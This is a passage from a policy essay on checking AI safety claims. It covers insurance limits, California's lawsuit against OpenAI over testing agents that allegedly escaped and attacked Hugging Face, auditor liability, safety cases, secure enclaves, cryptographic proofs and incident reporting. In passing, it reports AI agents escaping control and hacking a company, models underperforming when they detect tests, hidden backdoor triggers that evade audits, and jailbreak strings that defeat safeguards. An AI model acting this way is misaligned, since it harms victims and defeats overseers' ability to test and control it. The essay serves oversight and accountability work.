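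This is close to Hartford's model, and testing the agent itself provides better evidence than a questionnaire. But these firms earn more if businesses believe that uninsured AI is dangerous and certified AI is safe. To check that belief, outsiders would need to compare losses from certified agents with losses from similar uncertified ones, and the market is too young for a useful comparison. An insurer that pays the claims itself loses money if its standard is too lax, but an agency that earns commission and passes the claims on to other insurers would lose much less.

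Existing insurance cover is also small compared with the harm that worries lawmakers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 30% of the $1 billion disaster.

Insurers also have reason to be cautious because many of their customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If their failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. But if all 1,000 companies use one model and a fault in it would harm them all, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. An insurer that can't survive 1,000 claims in one year either refuses the business or caps what it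 pays.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over attacks by its agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls that attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

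California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That reply could also help the state, since a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

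The civil penalties may be trivial. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, although the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would total $400,000, a fifth of the cost of the $2 million precaution. The total could be much larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a judge to order changes to its testing, which would be closer to regulation than to damages.

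The suit covers conduct that most American testing arrangements miss, because the attack on Hugging Face arose during OpenAI's internal testing. It may also bring out more evidence. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and a judge can order the company to produce more. But the suit began four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. OpenAI will probably replace its models several times in that period.

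Victims can sue too. Under a California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, 2025). It can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

### When approval becomes a defence

Approval and liability can work side by side, but approval sometimes blocks liability claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that FDA premarket approval pre-empts, or blocks, most state-law claims that a device's design or labelling was unsafe. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. In 1996 the court had refused the same protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) process, largely because that process tests for equivalence, not safety. Most AI devices take that route, so their makers generally can't use this defence.

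Tying a company's protection from lawsuits to the strictness of the review has some logic. The FDA weighs a device's harm to some patients against its benefit to others, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device harmed. But a strict review can still miss faults. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a heart-defibrillator wire that was prone to fracture, after surgeons had implanted it in more than 200,000 patients. Federal courts dismissed many of the patients' claims because the FDA had approved the wire, although Medtronic later agreed to a settlement.

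California considered giving AI developers even broader protection. Newsom signed SB 813, an audit law, in September 2026. Under the original bill, certification by a private body would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, deploys it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. Lawmakers first weakened the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

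Supporters of legal protection think it would persuade companies to accept examinations that no law requires. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised an early version of the bill for rewarding cooperation and giving developers predictability. A certifier might also insist on precautions that a company would otherwise skip. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, so it stood to benefit from the demand that such protection would create.

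The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certifier required. Companies using the system would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could make any harm look intentional. Certifiers competing for business might lower their standards, as the auditors in Gujarat did. If the certifier didn't require the $2 million precaution, a defence that succeeded in 60% of cases would cut its expected saving from $5 million to $2 million. With a more reliable defence, the precaution would cost the developer more than it saved.

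A voluntary defence would also appeal most to developers that liability was already making careful. Suppose the certifier does require the precaution. A developer able to pay $1 billion expects to lose $10 million a year in damages without the precaution, so it would spend $2 million on the precaution and more on the certificate. A developer with only $100 million expects to lose $1 million a year, so it wouldn't spend $2 million to avoid that.

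The final wording of SB 813 avoids most of this danger because a court can still decide that an audited company was careless. Consumer lawyers had told the committee that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so the clause may change little. Mondaq finds the clause's exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, complained that the bill doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified" and that companies may feel pressure to get audits defensively. That pressure is an advantage for anyone who wants more audits, provided the audits are good.

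An audit can also hurt a company in court. A report that lists an unrepaired fault shows that the company knew about it, so the company's lawyers may prefer an audit that finds or records little. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) found that after cyberattacks, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing full reports on what went wrong, in case the reports become evidence. Companies and their insurers then have less to learn from.

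How much an audit should count in court depends on who chose the auditor and what the auditor tested. The governor's panel has suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors, according to CalMatters. A jury would have more reason to trust an assigned auditor than one the developer picked, especially if someone had repeated part of the work.

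## Evidence that outsiders can check for themselves

If other people can repeat an auditor's work, the public doesn't have to take the auditor's word for it. Some methods let outsiders test a system or challenge the argument that it is safe. Others use hardware or mathematics to show which model produced a test result.

### Testing by strangers

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photographs. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, and a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The follow-up also tested programs from two companies that the first study hadn't covered, and these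 misclassified 22.5% and 31% of darker-skinned women. The comparison is imperfect because there are no 2018 results for those two, but publicity seems to have made the first three improve quickly.

Tests like these can show that a fault exists, and anyone who doubts the result can run the same photographs through the program again, at least until the company changes it. The tests can't rule out other faults, though, and they work only on products that outsiders can use.

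People who test chatbots take a legal risk, because looking for dangerous answers often breaks a company's terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws, and a technical safe harbour would be a promise not to close their accounts. The most important condition is that the company can't be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had made themselves. The promise would cover only people who report what they find, which responds to a worry companies may have about criminals posing as researchers.

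*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, also backed safe harbours for outside evaluators. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adopted the report's ideas on whistleblowers and incident reports but gave evaluators no such protection. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and they want victims to still have someone to sue.

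Outsiders who find a flaw need somewhere to report it. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and other colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. The same flaw can affect several companies' systems. In 2023, researchers found that strings of characters designed to defeat the safeguards of freely downloadable models also worked on several commercial chatbots.

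Publishing test questions lets anyone repeat the test, but developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. Keeping the questions secret avoids this problem but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

### Arguments that critics can attack

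A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Suppose a developer claims that people can't use its new model to take over a company's computer network. Its safety case might have three steps.

1. In 60 attempts on simulated networks, the model never took full control.
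2. The testers got the most out of the model, and the simulated networks were no harder to attack than real ones.
3. The version that customers get is no more capable than the one tested.

Anyone with the test records can check the first step. But 60 failed attacks show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below about 5%. At a 5% rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so the claim is already too strong.

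The second step is the easiest to refute. A critic could give the model better hacking tools and more time, and find that it succeeds in four attempts out of 60. The model might also have performed below its ability because it detected the test. The third step fails if the developer retrains the model before release, or if customers connect it to software that the testers didn't have.

A critic needs to refute only one of the argument's three steps. If the steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%. If a step is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument is no longer a reason to think so.

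Safety cases work only if somebody competent tries to find the weak step in the argument. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared its safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser signed off the safety case without checking it properly.

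Developers can write such arguments for current models. Anthropic published one in 2025 on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. METR reviewed it, agreed that the risk was very low and disputed parts of the reasoning. The published argument and review are more useful to an outsider than a passing result, because readers can see where the experts disagree. But readers still have to trust the company to disclose the evidence that weakens its argument.

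### Secret questions for a secret model

When an evaluator sends secret questions to a company's model in the ordinary way, the company can read them. If the company instead gives the evaluator a copy of the model, the model could be stolen. A secure enclave can avoid both problems. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also uses secrets built in by its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave. Both sides can check this fingerprint before they send anything in.

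Trask and colleagues describe the first use of an enclave to test a company's secret model with another organisation's secret questions. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that had never been shown to a model. The questions came from the unreleased part of a benchmark by MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI. Each side approved the other's code, with secret parts blacked out, and the enclave ran the test. AVERI judged the answers without seeing the model, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a similar test with its own questions. A trial in 2024 had used only a public model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class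 AI model*.

AVERI still had to trust Google, because the enclave ran in Google's cloud and a Google service signed and verified the report on what was running there. AVERI also couldn't inspect some of the code that ran the model. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge these weaknesses and say that AVERI knew about this code and accepted the arrangement.

Both sides must also trust the chip makers. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and a company has that access when it tests its model in its own data centre.

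Enclaves used to be slow and expensive. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety tests on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in an enclave without a graphics processor. The tests cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that confidential mode on a newer chip reduced the work it could do by 11.5% to 20.2% under heavy use.

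Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing slowed Nvidia's later B200 chips by only 1% to 3% with a good set-up, but by 30% to 40% with a poor one. They tested models with up to 397 billion parameters. The study came from Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and measured speed, not security. The slowdown is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. NIST, the parent agency of America's AI testing centre, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

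An enclave can also show whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each answer comes with a signed record of which model produced it and how that model scored in the audit. A company that showed the auditor one version and sold another couldn't produce a matching record without defeating the hardware's security.

### Proof without a trusted chip

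A cryptographic proof lets outsiders check a computation without trusting the hardware that ran it. This works because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the time spent running a language model goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company says that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications.

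A checker can test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B without recomputing the product, by choosing a random column of numbers, r, and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 50 million operations. If C is wrong, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion, the chance that the two sides match is at most one in two billion.

Proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this check, and some also hide the matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses such a proof. The auditor first decides what to measure. The developer then commits to its model by sending a short code computed from the weights, which no other set of weights should match. The auditor reveals the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer returns a score with a proof that the committed model achieved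 it, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) had already proved test results this way for small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, but it was impractical for larger ones. *DiFR* (2025) estimated that an earlier system, zkLLM, would take about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and describes a rival one from Anthropic, FlashProve.

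| System | Largest model (parameters) | Time to make a proof | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for each run of the model | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, adding up parts measured separately | Yes, by design |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Yes |

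The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a text. That could be enough for a multiple-choice test but not for a long answer.

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A company wouldn't want to pay that for every customer's question, but an audit of 10,000 such requests would cost $640 and take one graphics processor about 11 days. However, Sable suits public models better than secret ones, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

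Sable also proves results for a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On one standard text, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the original model, so a company that wants to use the proof has to offer customers the simplified version.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, which takes only milliseconds but gives a weaker cryptographic guarantee. None of these methods is in routine use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered cryptographic proofs, and concluded that such proofs still need research and development. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, which would make them larger than any model in the table.

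### A genuine score on the wrong test

Even a perfect proof that a model refused 1,000 direct requests for help in making nerve gas doesn't show whether the model would help someone who split the work into 50 harmless-looking questions. Someone still has to decide which questions to test, and the public has to either trust that person's judgement or examine the questions.

Some dangers could escape any practical set of test questions. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can build a secret trigger into an AI classifier that nobody can find just by testing it. The classifier would behave normally in the audit and receive a valid proof of an excellent score.

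A developer can also prove a score that is high partly by luck. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one company tested 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best result. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors too high. A proof of that score would be valid, but nobody outside the company would see the other 26 scores unless the developer had to register every attempt.

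Hiding the weights can also make an audit less effective, since the teams that found the hidden goal in Anthropic's exercise had access to the model's internals. An enclave could in principle run an auditor's tools on a model's internals and release only the findings, but the pilot with Gemini didn't test this.

### Can anyone guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification for every allowed input. Suppose an insulin pump sets the hourly dose at 2a − b units, or zero if that is negative, where a and b are readings between 0 and 1. The dose is highest when a is 1 and b is 0, so it can never exceed 2 units. This proof covers infinitely many combinations of readings, too many to test one by one. It doesn't show that the sensors work or that 2 units is safe for the patient.

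Mathematical proof works on real software, but it takes a lot of labor. By 2009, researchers in Australia had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Neural networks are harder to verify. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Later tools have handled an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only to prove that tiny changes to a given picture can't alter its label. Proving that a chatbot never helps a terrorist would require a mathematical definition of that behavior, which nobody has.

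Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" think an AI could be checked without anyone having to understand the AI itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. For example, an AI could propose a plan for running a power grid and supply a proof that no line would overload. A small, trusted program could then check the proof before anyone acted on the plan.

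Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) argue that nobody can model biology or human society precisely enough to prove that the harms people fear most won't happen. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting what it does in a human body. Supporters reply that a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and that a cautious model can allow for uncertainty. That is a reasonable answer for power grids, where engineers already have good models, but much less so for a general chatbot. Even in cryptography, a proof may not cover the whole system. Anthropic formally proved that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it only tested the programs that carry it out.

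### Learning from failure

The remaining methods start after something has gone wrong, and the clearest results so far come from cars. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company eventually paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The cars had recorded video, so officials could compare Cruise's account with the footage.

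Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. As in Illinois, most of the definitions of such an incident require injury, death or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

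In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well incident reporting works in California or the EU. California keeps the reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The EU's rules don't require the Commission to publish the reports it receives. The public learned about the break-ins of summer 2026 mainly because the companies involved disclosed them. Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice, and California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

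An independent investigator with a right to the records could check what a company reports. METR's investigation of that attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, but it also enforces the rules, so it has a reason to overlook failures in its own supervision. American air-crash investigators are separate from the FAA, so they were able to blame the agency's weak oversight for contributing to the door-plug accident. Investigators of AI failures would also need records that nobody has altered. Each day, a developer could publish a short code computed from its logs, the same way it commits to a model, so that later changes would be detectable.

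Employees often know about a problem before any outsider does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. Fraud differs from unsafe engineering, but a whistleblower also provided Boeing's survey on pressure in its certification unit.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

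The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer outside that group who sees a colleague falsify a safety test may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to a newspaper. The first public summary of what employees have reported under SB 53 is due in 2027.
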